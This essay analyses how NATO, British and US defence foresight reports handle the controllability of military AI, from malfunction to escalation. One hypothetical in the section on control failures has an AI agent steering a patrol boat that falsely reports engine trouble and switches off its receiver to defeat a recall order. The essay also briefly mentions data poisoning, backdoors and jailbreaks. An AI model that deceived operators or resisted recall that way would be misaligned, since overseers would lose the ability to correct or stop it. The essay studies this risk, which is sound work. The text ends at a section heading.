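# How defence foresight reports treat the controllability of military AI

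## What defence foresight reports are and what control can mean in them

A defence foresight report is a public document in which a defence ministry, a military alliance or an intelligence agency describes what the world and its wars may look like in 10 to 30 years. Officials write these reports to inform planning, not to set policy. Planning has to start early because a warship ordered today may still be at sea in the 2050s, and its capabilities have to be decided now. Artificial intelligence (AI) appears in all the main report series, mostly as a means to decide faster, steer uncrewed vehicles and sort intelligence. As armed forces hand more of this work to machines, controllability becomes more important. Controllability is the degree to which people can direct an AI system, foresee what it will do, and correct or stop it in time.

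### Who writes the reports, and how

NATO's technology series comes from its Science & Technology Organization, a network of about 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts. In *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040*, Reding and Eaton (2020) assessed how each of eight emerging technologies, including AI and autonomy, might help or threaten NATO's forces over 20 years. Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues (2023) updated that work in *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043*. The NATO Science & Technology Organization's latest edition, *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, is mainly for senior leaders and ties technology more closely to geopolitics.

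In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's in-house think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, did this work for two decades. According to the ministry's *Defence Futures* page, the centre became Defence Futures after a reorganisation in July 2024 and is now Defence Futures and Force Design. Its main product is *Global Strategic Trends*. The sixth edition came out in 2018, and the seventh, published in 2024, looks out to 2055. *Future Operating Environment 2035* (2015) and its replacement, *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026), are companion papers that cover a shorter period and focus more on the battlefield.

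The US counterpart is *Global Trends*, from the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies. The council published an edition every four years from 1997, early in each presidential term, but has published none since March 2021. In August 2025, Axios reported in *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) was abolishing the group that produced the report. In its *Fact Sheet* on the cuts, ODNI accused the group of breaking analytic standards in a draft 2025 edition to push a political agenda. The intelligence agencies also issue an annual threat assessment, which gives their coordinated official view, mostly of the near term, so it is not foresight in the strict sense. The Department of Defense issues its own long-range outlooks.

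The methods overlap a good deal. Nearly every team starts with trend analysis, which means collecting evidence of changes already under way and projecting them forward. For the 2018 edition, the UK Ministry of Defence commissioned more than 70 pieces of research from 42 institutions. Reding and colleagues reviewed over 4,000 articles, books and reports, and used software to search millions of journal articles and abstracts for signs of activity. They also placed technologies on NASA's nine-step readiness scale, which runs from "basic principles observed" to proven use on a mission.

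Expert surveys fill gaps that documents leave. NATO's scientists ask their network how mature a technology is and how much it will matter. Reding and colleagues graded military impact as moderate (an improvement of 10 to 50%), high (50 to 100%) or revolutionary (more than 100%, or the ability to do a previously impractical task). The improvement could be in speed, range, lethality, dependability or another defining quality. Because every grade describes an improvement, an expert who expected AI to make a force faster but also harder to direct could grade only the gain in speed.

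Teams also use games and scenarios. In February 2021 NATO ran an online exercise in which more than 200 officers, officials, academics and industry staff, split into groups of eight to fourteen, tried out new technologies in four fictional situations. Scenarios are broader in scope. A team picks a few major uncertainties, resolves them in different ways and describes the worlds that result. The 2018 British edition has four such worlds, and the 2024 edition and *Global Trends* have five each. The UK Ministry of Defence tested the findings of its 2026 paper against the five worlds of the 2024 edition and kept mainly what those worlds had in common. Features that recur in all five are "good bets" for force designers, and a separate list covers unlikely events with grave consequences. A danger that arises in only one world is left out unless it qualifies for that list.

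Readers can check this more fully for some reports than for others. NATO's 2023 edition has a second volume on methods and data. The 2025 edition's second volume is classified, and its public volume has a short list of sources and techniques. *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* criticises the 2025 edition for "methodological opacity", among other faults, and this criticism is fair on the public evidence. *Visions of the Future* (Alahmed, Barhdadi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 280 works on future conflict, in partnership with the UN's disarmament research institute. It found that government publications cover shorter time horizons than independent ones and keep closer to national security concerns. The sample may explain some of this difference, since it includes 38 national security strategies, which governments write for the next few years.

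### Foresight, forecasting, strategy and doctrine

A forecast gives the likelihood of a particular event by a particular date, so anyone can score it afterwards. Foresight offers a range of possible futures to prepare for. In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence declined to attach probabilities to the findings of its foresight report, calling such figures "simplistic, and probably misleading", and the 2024 edition starts from the premise that nobody can predict the future. These reports can therefore rarely be wrong in the ordinary sense. It is fairer to judge them by whether they described a possibility early and clearly enough for a planner to act on it.

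Foresight reports can also contain loose forecasts. Reding and Eaton, for example, expected AI and autonomy to have a significant effect on military capabilities within five to ten years at the latest, and quantum technology to take 10 to 20 years.

Strategy sets goals and commits resources to them, while doctrine sets out how forces should operate with what they have. Concepts sit between foresight and doctrine. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures and Force Design (F&FD)* page describes them as looking at how Defence might fight over the next 15 years. The ministry assigns joint doctrine to a separate team. A rule about human control of weapons would normally be in a policy or a doctrine manual, so its absence from a foresight report does not show that the ministry has no such rule.

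Most of the reports carry a disclaimer. NATO's three editions use almost the same words: the report "does not represent the official opinion or position of NATO" or of individual governments, but offers "considered advice". The National Intelligence Council presents *Global Trends* as its own perspective, not as US policy or the coordinated view of the intelligence agencies. These disclaimers establish who is responsible for the text, but the reports can still have a large influence. The chief of the defence staff and the ministry's top civil servant signed the foreword to the 2018 edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*, and officials presented the 2024 edition as "an important body of evidence" for that year's defence review. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that prepares the alliance's forces for the future, runs a parallel two-year cycle in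 which a trends study leads to a study of future operations and then informs long-term capability planning.

### The reports and their dates

In this report, earlier editions are those published before 30 November 2022, when the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and later editions are those published after it. The chatbot brought large language models (LLMs) into wide use. LLMs are AI models trained on large amounts of text, and they can write, reason and, with tools attached, carry out tasks.

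| Report | Author | Published | Looks ahead to | Standing | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Future Operating Environment 2035* | UK Ministry of Defence | 2015 | 2035 | Not the government's official position; since withdrawn | Earlier |
| *Global Strategic Trends*, sixth edition | UK Ministry of Defence | 2018 | About 2050 | Not official policy; view of the ministry's think tank | Earlier |
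| *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* | Reding and Eaton | March 2020 | 2040 | Advice to NATO leaders, not NATO's position | Earlier |
| *Global Trends 2040* | National Intelligence Council | March 2021 | 2040 | The council's view, not US policy | Earlier |
| *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043* | Reding and colleagues | March 2023 | 2043 | Advice to NATO leaders, not NATO's position | Later by date, largely written before |
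| *Global Strategic Trends*, seventh edition | UK Ministry of Defence | September 2024 | 2055 | Not official policy | Later |
| *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* | NATO Science & Technology Organization | April 2025 | 2045 | Advice to NATO leaders, not NATO's position | Later |
| *Future Operating Environments 2040* | UK Ministry of Defence | March 2026 | 2040 | Not official policy or strategy | Later |

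NATO (2023) launched the 2023–2043 report less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, but much of its analysis is older than the publication date suggests. Reding and colleagues relied heavily on the alliance's "technology watch cards", short assessments of single technologies that were current as of October 2022. They took their grades of military impact mostly from the 2020 edition and a survey. Many of the pictures are newer than the analysis, as the team made them with Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator released in December 2022.

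British editions take even longer to prepare. Work on the 2018 report began in early 2016. The team for the 2024 report was already arranging interviews when COVID-19 lockdowns stopped travel, so some of its research must also predate ChatGPT. Sparse coverage of LLMs in a 2023 report is therefore weak evidence of what the same team would have written a year later.

### Three kinds of control failure

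People use "loss of control" for different events, and an invented case helps distinguish them. Two states are in a crisis over a strait. One sends an uncrewed patrol boat to shadow the other's frigate. Software steers the boat and keeps it two nautical miles from the frigate. The software can recommend a warning shot, but the boat's gun fires only if an operator ashore confirms, and the operator can recall the boat at any time. Neither government wants a fight. If all goes well, the boat follows the frigate for a day, the frigate leaves and the boat returns to port.

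In a variation of this example, the frigate's crew broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals, and the boat's software calculates that it is two miles away while it closes to a few hundred metres. This is a *malfunction*, meaning that the system does something its makers and users did not intend because of error, confusing input or enemy interference. A programming mistake or a cluster of fishing boats unlike anything in the software's training data could have the same result. With luck, the operator sees the frigate growing on the screen and recalls the boat.

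Control can also fail when the navigation signals work, for example if the operator has thirty boats to watch. A helicopter takes off from the frigate on a routine flight and heads towards one of them. The software recommends a warning shot, as its designers specified for an approaching military aircraft. With a minute to look, the operator would have seen that the flight was harmless, but nine other alerts are waiting, so the operator confirms. This is *loss of supervision*, in which people are formally in charge but cannot follow, question or stop the system in the time available. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes it worse. It can also cause much the same failure with a single boat if, after months of sound recommendations, the operator has got used to pressing "confirm" without reading.

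The example of one boat also illustrates the third kind if an AI agent built on an LLM replaces the boat's steering software. In training, the developers rewarded the agent for time spent in contact with its target. The government decides to calm the crisis, and the operator orders the boat home. The agent falsely reports engine trouble and keeps following the frigate. The operator tries a backup radio channel and finds that the agent has switched off the receiver. This is *loss of control to the system*, in which an AI system acts towards ends of its own in ways its operators cannot correct. Here, the agent's actions serve an aim produced by training, staying in contact, which conflicts with the operator's orders. Having such an aim need not imply consciousness or hostility.

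A jammed rudder would also keep the boat from coming home, but it would stay jammed in the same way whatever the operators tried next, whereas the agent changes its behaviour to defeat the new attempt.

These kinds of failure need different remedies. Better protection against false signals would have prevented the first incident, but it would not have helped the operator with thirty boats, who needs fewer boats or more time. An emergency stop works for many malfunctions, but only if someone notices the problem in time, and an agent that resists recall may disable it. Real incidents can also involve more than one kind of failure, as when an overloaded operator misses a navigation error that an operator with a single boat would have caught.

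### Unpredictability and escalation

"Unpredictable" causes similar trouble, because it can describe the future of the technology, the behaviour of a particular system or the actions of a rival. A planner in 2026 does not know whether the patrol boats of 2040 will plan whole missions unaided or still be unreliable at distinguishing a frigate from a tanker at night. Even once a boat is finished, an engineer cannot test every response of its software to fog, fishing boats and false signals. Neither the planner nor the engineer can tell whether the foreign captain will ignore the boat, ram it or sink it.

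Better forecasting can reduce uncertainty about the technology, as testing can for the system and intelligence or a hotline can for the rival. Only uncertainty about the system bears directly on controllability. A report can therefore repeatedly call the future unpredictable without addressing whether a commander can foresee what a weapon will do.

Strategic studies has long distinguished escalation that leaders choose from escalation they do not intend. Barry Posen argued in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) that conventional attacks could unintentionally endanger an opponent's nuclear forces and so push the opponent towards using them. Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, set out a more general scheme in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008). In their scheme, escalation is *inadvertent* when a deliberate act crosses a line that the actor did not know the other side had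 drawn. It is *accidental* when a conflict widens because of an act that nobody with authority intended, such as an aircrew bombing the wrong target.

In one case, the original patrol boat is working properly, and its commander orders it in from two miles to half a mile to photograph the frigate's deck. The frigate's captain has secret instructions to treat any uncrewed craft within a mile as a floating bomb, and opens fire. This is inadvertent escalation, because the commander chose the approach deliberately without knowing about the one-mile limit. In a second case, the commander gives no such order, and the false navigation signals carry the boat to the same spot. The captain still opens fire, but the escalation is accidental because nobody in authority chose the approach.

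This distinction is less clear when a commander delegates a decision to software. Suppose the commander lets the software choose any distance between a quarter of a mile and three miles, and it chooses half a mile. The commander intended to allow that range but never considered an approach to half a mile. Whether the result is inadvertent or accidental depends on whether permission to choose counts as intention, which is unclear from the two definitions.

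Inadvertent escalation does not require a failure of control. In the photograph case, the operator could have stopped the boat at any time but had no reason to. A report can therefore discuss AI and escalation at length without addressing controllability. A failure of control also need not cause escalation, since an agent that does not obey a recall order may follow a frigate for a week without provoking anyone.

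### Four questions, and why counting words misleads

To compare passages across the reports, it helps to ask who loses control, what causes the loss, what consequence follows and what remedy the report proposes. The one who loses control may be an operator at a console, a commander, a government or people in general, and these are very different worries.

In 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence warned that rising defence spending and investment in new technologies could "fuel instability and increase the risk of miscalculation". The consequence is clear enough, but the cause is broad, and the warning does not involve anyone losing control of a machine. The remedies in the same passage are resilience, agility, new forms of deterrence and restored trust, which mostly concern relations between rivals.

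Counting the word "control" in each report would tell us almost nothing, because the word often refers to something other than whether people can stop an AI system. Reding and Eaton quote NATO's secretary general on arms control, which means agreements between states to limit weapons. In the 2023 edition, "Consult, Command, and Control" is the category of military capability through which commanders direct their forces, and the phrase recurs wherever a technology is assessed against NATO's list. In 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence describes an environment crowded with states, proxies, criminals and private contractors as "difficult to coordinate, command and control".

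The opposite error, overlooking a relevant passage because it doesn't use the word "control", is harder to catch. Reding and colleagues reproduce a NATO list of features that planners expect in future conflict. The list includes the compression of decision-making and the use of automated and possibly autonomous systems in operations where "humans are not directly involved in the decision cycle". Together these two features come close to describing lost supervision, but a search for "control" would miss both.

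## NATO's science and technology trends reports, 2020 to 2025

NATO's scientists published more about the controllability of AI in March 2023 than in April 2025, although LLMs spread around the world in between. The 2023 edition has a public technical volume with 31 pages of appendices on AI and autonomy, which cover unreliable software, operators who trust it too much, and combat too fast for people to direct. The 2025 edition has a six-page chapter on AI and quantum technology, mostly about competition between states. Its other chapters contain a few sentences on control, including the edition's main claim about AI and escalation.

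### AI as an advantage in the 2020 edition

Reding and Eaton cover AI in nine pages and autonomy in ten, in appendices that follow a summary for senior decision-makers. In the summary, they expect many key military technologies to become intelligent, interconnected, distributed and digital by 2040. "Intelligent" covers built-in AI and a "symbiotic" partnership between AI and people. They think that AI, large data sets, cheap sensors and autonomous machines might together give NATO a "decision advantage", the ability to understand a situation and act on it before an opponent does.

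In the summary, Reding and Eaton attribute the threat to NATO to opponents who have the same technology. They do not mention people losing control of machines. Their main caution about NATO's own use of AI is that the alliance will find it hard to consider legal, policy, economic and organisational limits early in development. They use "unpredictable" to describe the security environment, so the word refers to rivals and events. They quote the historian Melvin Kranzberg's remark that technology is "neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral", and conclude that someone will inevitably use new technologies in war and that NATO should work out how.

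Reding and colleagues later reused the 2020 definition of autonomy, which is a system's ability to respond to uncertain situations "without human interference" by devising and choosing its own courses of action. By this definition, a patrol boat becomes more autonomous as its operator has less to do. The definition does not cover whether the operator can still step in.

### Brittleness and trust in the 2023 edition

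Brittle software works well in familiar conditions and fails in others. Reding and colleagues warn that new scenarios, inputs or settings can make an AI system unreliable. They add that an enemy can make it less reliable still by "poisoning" its training data or feeding it inputs designed to mislead it. A developer who builds on a freely available model may also import a hidden backdoor. This report classes these problems as malfunctions. The team uses "unpredictable" to describe the behaviour of the system itself.

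Many AI systems are also opaque, so people cannot readily see why they made a particular recommendation. Reding and colleagues point out that this damages trust and can make an attack harder to detect. They name automation bias as a danger for "military and political decision-makers and operators", so the people who might lose control include governments as well as individual operators. They are concerned both that people will rely on flawed systems and that they will distrust sound ones.

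The report repeatedly warns that if these problems persist, they could lead to another "AI winter", a period in which confidence and funding collapse. It repeats a suggestion from the 2020 edition that one could arrive within five to ten years. The concern is that NATO would lose the benefits of AI, rather than control of a weapon, and this affects what counts as a remedy. The appendix contains elements of programmes to increase trust, which succeed when operators accept more of a machine's advice, and of programmes to make trust accurate, which succeed when operators accept good advice and reject bad.

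Reding and colleagues call trust "the Achilles heel of human-machine teaming", in which people and AI share a task. Their first remedy is explainable AI, meaning techniques that show the reasons for a system's assessment and its limits. Their second is testing and assurance, which they consider one of the hardest parts of putting AI into service, particularly when systems keep learning after delivery. A navy might test and approve a patrol boat's software in May, but by September the test results would describe an earlier version. Reding and colleagues want tools that check reliability in real time, and recognise that the ability to adapt has to be balanced against the need for formal approval.

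Human–machine teaming raises a further problem because the machine may also judge whether to trust the human. The autonomy appendix opens with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, one of which obliges robots to obey people. Five pages later, Reding and colleagues describe research into how AI could assess whether to trust an operator's input, and into when AI should take over from a person. This has sensible uses, since a boat ordered to ram a ferry should probably treat the order as a sign that its radio link has been hijacked. But a system with authority to discount its operator's input might also discount a genuine recall, and the report does not examine that case.

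### Speed and human control

Reding and colleagues see speed mainly as an advantage. They argue that a force gains "critical leverage" by completing the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop) faster. They also expect armed forces to adopt intelligent systems more quickly as those systems surpass human abilities, until networks of machines compete with one another.

The reports' strongest passage on control concerns defence against swarms, large groups of cooperating drones. Fights between robotic combat vehicles "may be too fast for human control", so the reports expect AI to run the "kill chain", the whole sequence from finding a target to destroying it. They treat this loss of supervision as a condition of future combat for which NATO should design its defences. They propose more automation as the remedy, which is understandable because a ship that waits for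 a person to approve each shot may sink before it can fire enough to defend itself. The passage does not explain how anyone would stop the defending swarm if it misidentified its target.

Elsewhere the same team calls for "meaningful human control" and for defence users to keep considering the "appropriate level" of human control and accountability, but it defines neither phrase in the AI appendix. According to the autonomy appendix, human judgement over targeting and firing is still the main operating concept, so the team treats fully automated combat as a prospect rather than current practice.

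Some of the capabilities that Reding and colleagues hope for would reduce human control by design. They look forward to uncrewed underwater vehicles that work for months without human intervention "or even communications". An operator cannot recall a vehicle that is out of contact, so its safety depends on what its makers foresaw and the limits they built in before it left port.

Reding and colleagues also report that uncrewed systems often need more people and demand more attention from them, and they propose smarter autonomy as the answer. In the example of the operator with thirty boats, smarter software would handle the routine alerts and pass on only the urgent ones. This could restore supervision by giving the operator time to look. It would work only if the software could tell which alerts were urgent, and the team identifies judging urgency as a continuing weakness, particularly in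 self-driving vehicles.

### Strange behaviour and general AI

Reding and colleagues treat unpredictable behaviour differently when the AI belongs to an opponent. Under "aberrant behaviour" in a list of threats from enemy forces, they call unanticipated behaviour a liability but also a strength, because AI can invent strategies that no person has thought of. They argue that enemy weapons whose behaviour is "often unpredictable and inexplicable" would make a "formidable adversary", especially since a rival may accept fewer legal and ethical limits.

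A commander cannot easily plan against an enemy weapon that behaves unpredictably, but the enemy's own officers might not foresee its behaviour either. If the weapon strayed across a border against its owner's wishes, it could cause accidental escalation, starting a fight that neither side wanted. The AI appendix does not discuss this possibility, and its discussion of military implications does not cover escalation between states.

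The 2023 report gives AGI slightly more attention than the 2025 report does. Reding and colleagues include it among the appendix's keywords and describe the latest wave of AI research as a step towards it. They suggest that chips modelled on the brain could open a path to AGI for both NATO and its opponents, "with attendant concerns about the long-term implications", but do not say what the concerns are. AGI also appears on one of the "conjecture cards", which are short prompts for discussions and war games. In the card's scenario, AI has surpassed the capabilities of humanity, and players are left to decide who controls it, if anyone does.

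The report barely discusses LLMs, and its AI appendix does not use the term. The appendix lists transformers, the type of neural network on which LLMs depend, as one technique under the heading of an older type of network. It does anticipate systems that hold human-like conversations, and another conjecture card describes a "virtual command advisor" that reasons like a person. The report does not consider an agent that carries out a long task and resists correction, so its analysis largely omits the third kind of control failure, loss of control to the system.

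### What the 2022 survey shows about timing

The 2023 edition draws on a survey of NATO's scientific network that ran from early September to the beginning of November 2022, closing a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. Around 400 of roughly 5,000 people replied, a response rate of about 8%, which Reding and colleagues describe as average for a survey of its kind. Participants assessed only the technologies they knew, so fewer must have answered on AI.

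The results divide AI into four parts. The readiness scores use NASA's nine-step scale, on which levels 3 and 4 mean an idea has worked in an experiment or a laboratory.

| Part of AI | Expected military impact | Readiness level | Expected maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI methods | Revolutionary | 3–4 | 2035 or later |
| Applications | High | 5–6 | 2025–2030 |
| Countering AI | Revolutionary | 3–4 | 2030–2035 |
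| Human–machine symbiosis | Revolutionary | 3–4 | 2035 or later |

The gap between the second and fourth rows is the most useful evidence on control in the 2023 edition. "Symbiosis" covers explainable AI, trust, and testing and assurance, so the respondents expected armed forces to have mature AI applications at least five years before they had mature ways of understanding and checking those applications. Reding and colleagues give these dates in the appendix but don't comment on the gap.

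The exact dates are only a rough guide. "Symbiosis" is a broad label, and some respondents may have been thinking of smooth conversation with machines or even direct links between machines and the brain. Specialists who volunteer for a survey may also be more enthusiastic about their field than those who don't. Still, the order of the dates fits what the team writes elsewhere about the difficulty of testing AI. At separate meetings, one of NATO's expert panels named "human trust in autonomy" and "general purpose artificial intelligence" among the important emerging issues.

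### AI as a race in the 2025 edition

By 2025, the NATO Science & Technology Organization had replaced the series' chapters on single technologies with six broader "macro trends". AI comes mainly under the second, "Race for AI and Quantum Superiority".

In that chapter the organisation calls AI and quantum technology "less predictable and more disruptive" than other fields. The phrase refers to their "long-term effects across various sectors", not to how AI systems behave. The organisation compares them with autonomy, which it considers similarly wide-ranging but easier to predict. It recommends assessing the likely impact of AI and quantum technology.

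The chapter's three key judgements are that AI and quantum technology will need good data and digital infrastructure, that countries will compete for talent, and that like-minded nations will have to pool expertise and resources "to win this race". None of them concerns control. The advice to leaders is similar, and includes national quantum strategies and closer scientific cooperation. The advice does include considering the trade-offs of the race, but the ones discussed are access to data, demand for energy and the effects on the climate.

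The report has one sentence on AGI. After predicting that generative AI will transform research, the NATO Science & Technology Organization adds that AGI, if anyone develops it, will have effects that are "even more revolutionary". It does not define AGI or give a date for it and, unlike in 2023, does not mention long-term concerns.

The report does discuss danger in its chapter on synthetic biology, the redesign of living organisms. One of that chapter's three key judgements is that the risks of harmful use are "enormous", and another concerns safeguards for research. Its advice to leaders includes global biosafety standards and precautions in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The AI chapter has no equivalent advice on testing, containment or shutdown.

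### The crisis communication claim and its source

The first chapter, on competition between states, contains the main claim about AI and escalation. The NATO Science & Technology Organization says that rapid AI integration could transform the usual methods of preventing conflict. This leads experts to "doubt whether traditional crisis communication mechanisms can sufficiently address coming risks". Governments use such mechanisms, including hotlines and calls between defence ministers, to try to stop an incident from becoming a war.

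In the NATO sentence, governments lose control of a crisis. The sentence attributes this to AI integration in general and doesn't explain how AI would make a hotline less useful. That explanation is in the footnote's only source, *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024), an article on the legal and security website Lawfare. The article makes two separate points that the NATO sentence combines.

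Communication channels between the United States and China are unreliable for reasons that do not depend on AI. Chinese officials cut them off after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. In 2023, when a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, they did not answer calls from the US defence secretary. The two armed forces had reopened lines of communication by the end of that year, but Bresnick reports that experts worry these will not be enough to limit escalation in future incidents. He gives a political explanation, that Beijing believes it can gain from a crisis and keeps Washington waiting as a form of pressure.

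Bresnick's other point does concern AI, and comes from a review of more than 50 Chinese academic articles on the future of warfare. Most of the scholars work for the Chinese armed forces or the defence industry. The large majority fear that faster operations and delegating decisions to machines could make conflicts escalate out of control. They also think that complex systems that nobody can fully explain may behave unpredictably and cause miscalculation. Some worry that an AI fault could make nuclear command systems less reliable, or that countries in a race will deploy systems before testing them properly. He says the scholars also worry about losing control of autonomous systems whose actions then contribute to escalation.

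The source's statement about losing control of military AI is more direct than anything in the NATO volume that cites it. The 2025 text keeps the conclusion about crisis communication and attributes it to "experts", but leaves out who fears what and the mechanisms that would have helped a planner see where problems could arise.

The Chinese evidence also has limits. Bresnick cautions that the articles are not official guidance, and sees no sign that Beijing will soon change how it manages crises. He finds that almost every paper that dealt with AI and escalation predicted that AI would make dangerous spirals harder to control, but he does not say how many of the 50 papers dealt with the subject. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, a short note from CSET, the Georgetown University centre where he works, says the article draws on his longer study of the technological obstacles to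 China's military AI. A search for obstacles may turn up more worried authors than a random sample of Chinese military writing would.

NATO's claim could still be right. A hotline can calm a crisis only if the caller knows what their own forces have done, has time to call, and can make those forces stop. Suppose false navigation signals cause the uncrewed patrol boat in the strait to approach the foreign frigate. The boat's government can call, explain the error and recall the boat. If the boat opens fire within seconds, the call comes too late. If an AI agent steers the boat and defeats attempts to recall it, the government may promise a withdrawal that never happens, and the other side may conclude that the government lied. On this reasoning, the value of crisis communication depends on controllability. Neither the NATO text nor the article makes this argument.

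The two sources also differ on remedies. Bresnick wants American and Chinese officials to discuss military AI before the next crisis and work towards norms for its use during one. The NATO Science & Technology Organization advises leaders to consider several future scenarios, perhaps using simulations, and writes that "traditional notions of deterrence and escalation must adapt". It does not recommend a new communication channel or a limit on what AI may do in a crisis.

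### Passages on control in other chapters

The second mention of AI and escalation is in the last chapter, which covers dependence on technology. The NATO Science & Technology Organization writes that AI already gives military leaders real-time decision support. Because the technology is imperfect, allied forces require people to be "in the loop", which usually means a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. The organization adds that relying too much on AI to make decisions could have "major unintended implications for battlefield escalation".

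This is the clearest description of lost supervision in the 2025 volume, but the safeguard it describes, keeping a person in the loop, does not prevent the danger. The overloaded operator with thirty boats was in the loop and still approved the warning shot. Having a person in the loop helps only if that person has the time, information and confidence to refuse. Reding and colleagues called this problem automation bias in 2023. The 2025 volume refers more loosely to over-reliance, and the only remedy it mentions is that companies are working on "human-centred design".

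The passage is also unclear about whether it means inadvertent or accidental escalation. Better knowledge of the opponent would help prevent inadvertent escalation, while better control of the machine would help prevent accidental escalation. As long as people do approve each decision, inadvertent escalation seems more likely.

In the 2025 report's chapter on public trust, the NATO Science & Technology Organization warns that someone could use a backdoor to insert false or malicious data into an AI model and so manipulate decisions. It tells operators and decision-makers to think carefully about relying too much on such systems. Reding and colleagues described the same kind of malfunction in military AI two years earlier, when they called for ways to protect NATO's own systems. The 2025 examples come from medicine, manufacturing and finance.

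LLMs appear by name only in this chapter, mainly as a way to produce persuasive propaganda and to detect harmful content online. The organisation considers it "nearly certain" that chatbots will be able to influence human behaviour and decisions, and adds that nobody has a method for measuring this influence. The same issue would arise for an officer who consults a chatbot about a target, but the chapter discusses only the general public. Its remedies are education, regulation, better communication and support for NATO's principles of responsible use.

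The volume comes closest to describing the third kind of control failure, loss of control to the system, in the claim that AI chatbots "are able to trick existing safeguards and produce dangerous information" despite their developers' efforts. Taken literally, this means that the chatbots deceive their makers. However, the footnote cites a June 2024 news story headlined "A dangerous new jailbreak for AI chatbots was just discovered". A jailbreak is a technique that a user applies to get past a chatbot's restrictions, so the user does the tricking. Such misuse is a real failure of safeguards, but it does not show an AI system pursuing ends of its own.

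### What the 2025 surveys and the second volume can add

Each chapter of the 2025 edition opens with a chart that gives each trend a score from 0 to 10 for its expected impact on NATO and an expected date of "full maturity" between 2025 and 2045. The NATO Science & Technology Organization surveyed its experts several times, held two workshops in 2024, and used AI tools to help review national strategies and think-tank reports. The public volume does not give the number of survey respondents or the response rate.

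The 2025 charts show which broad trends the experts considered most important and most immediate, but they would reveal little about control even with a very large sample. A scientist who expects AI to win battles could give it the same nine out of ten as one who expects it to start them. AI also shares its score with quantum technology, so the chart cannot separate the two. And it is hard to know what respondents understood by the full maturity of a trend such as "Fragmenting Public Trust". The 2022 survey yields some evidence on control, unlike the 2025 charts, because it covered human–machine symbiosis separately.

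The classified second volume may contain more. The NATO Science & Technology Organization describes it as recommendations for equipping the alliance with the technology it needs "to support future warfighting". That could include a technical assessment of AI, or tests and safeguards, but the public description mentions neither. A direct comparison with 2023 is also partly unfair, because the 2023 team published its technical analysis, while the later team published an overview for senior leaders. Some of the difference in coverage must come from that choice, but it does not explain the coverage in the key judgements, which are the points the later team most wanted those leaders to remember.

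A conference held in the week NATO published its 2025 report suggests that human–machine teaming was still under discussion. *Science and technology trends* (2025), a summary from Wilton Park, the British government's conference centre, lists judgements that will inform NATO's use of new technology. One is that interaction between people and machines is growing in importance, and the summary describes soldiers' psychological responses to autonomous machines as "of particular note". NATO's report has no key judgement on this. It predicts that better cooperation between people and machines will bring battlefield advantages, and mentions soldiers' psychology mainly in connection with implants and wearable devices.

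### The Strategic Foresight Analysis

NATO's other foresight series starts from the security environment instead of technology. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* (2024) looks ahead to 2043 and replaces the 2017 edition. It is meant to give member states a shared picture of the future, since their own studies "do not align by default". The command held ten workshops and drew on more than 800 experts from allied countries. Its summary of the findings, *Navigating the Future* (2024), adds that the team developed scenarios and used AI to search for early signs of change.

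This approach suits uncertainty about rivals better than a survey of scientists about technology does. But the analysis assumes that the present attitudes of NATO's strategic competitors will last. Although this gives planners a stable starting point, it sets aside part of the question that matters most for escalation, which is how a rival might change its behaviour when both sides use AI. NATO Allied Command Transformation assigned the closer study of opponents, the battlefield and modern warfare to a follow-up, the *Future Operating Environment 2024*, which it planned as support for classified work on adversaries' strategies and capabilities.

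## The UK's Global Strategic Trends, 2018 and 2024

The executive summary of *Global Strategic Trends* was clearer about human control of weapons in 2018 than in 2024. In the summary of the sixth edition (2018), the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that policy, "not technology", would determine whether a person must take part in a decision to use lethal force. The summary of the seventh edition (2024) treats AI mainly as an economic force, a problem for regulators and something that states compete over, and does not mention human approval of lethal force. However, it gives more prominence to escalation, linking new technology to miscalculation, a connection that the 2018 edition made only deep in its conflict chapter.

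The two summaries can be compared directly because they are similar in length and have the same audience, but they don't cover everything in each edition. The seventh edition has full chapters on information and technology and on conflict, together more than 40 pages long, so a gap in its summary is evidence only of the editors' priorities.

### AI's place in the lists and charts

The key to a chart near the front of the 2018 edition lists 16 "focus areas", with numbers that identify their bubbles on the chart. "Harnessing artificial intelligence" is number 1. The executive summary covers the same 16 subjects in a different order, beginning with climate change, and AI comes eleventh. The UK Ministry of Defence does not describe either order as a ranking.

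The chart plots the size of each subject's impact against the uncertainty over whether that impact will happen. Larger bubbles mean assessments varied more. The ministry drew on several sources, including a crowd-sourced survey. "Uncertainty" concerns the development of a technology and its effects on the world, not the behaviour of a particular system. As in NATO's 2025 charts, a high score for impact could reflect hope or fear.

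Under its AI heading, the ministry's summary lists three implications: governments should help build public trust in AI; the UK and its allies need a technical, legal and ethical framework for using it; and failing to understand it could create vulnerabilities and give competitors an advantage. The framework is the most relevant to controllability, since its technical part could include testing and a reliable way to stop a system, but the summary gives no details.

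The 2024 edition replaces the focus areas with 22 trends. AI appears by name in the eighth, which is that societies and economies will become "increasingly automated and artificial intelligence-dependent". The numbering is not a ranking either. A new chart, which the UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges is subjective, plots each trend's impact on global security against uncertainty about how the trend will turn out.

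The change from "harnessing" to "dependent" is notable because dependence can weaken control even when a system works as designed. A port authority may be able to switch off the software that schedules its cranes, but if nobody remembers how to run the port by hand, doing so means closing the port. The ministry's summary of the trend does not explore this. Its account of the wider driver, technological advance and connectivity, is mostly about improvements in "virtually every area of human endeavour", with a brief warning about the weaponisation of technology.

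### Autonomy in the 2018 economic chapter

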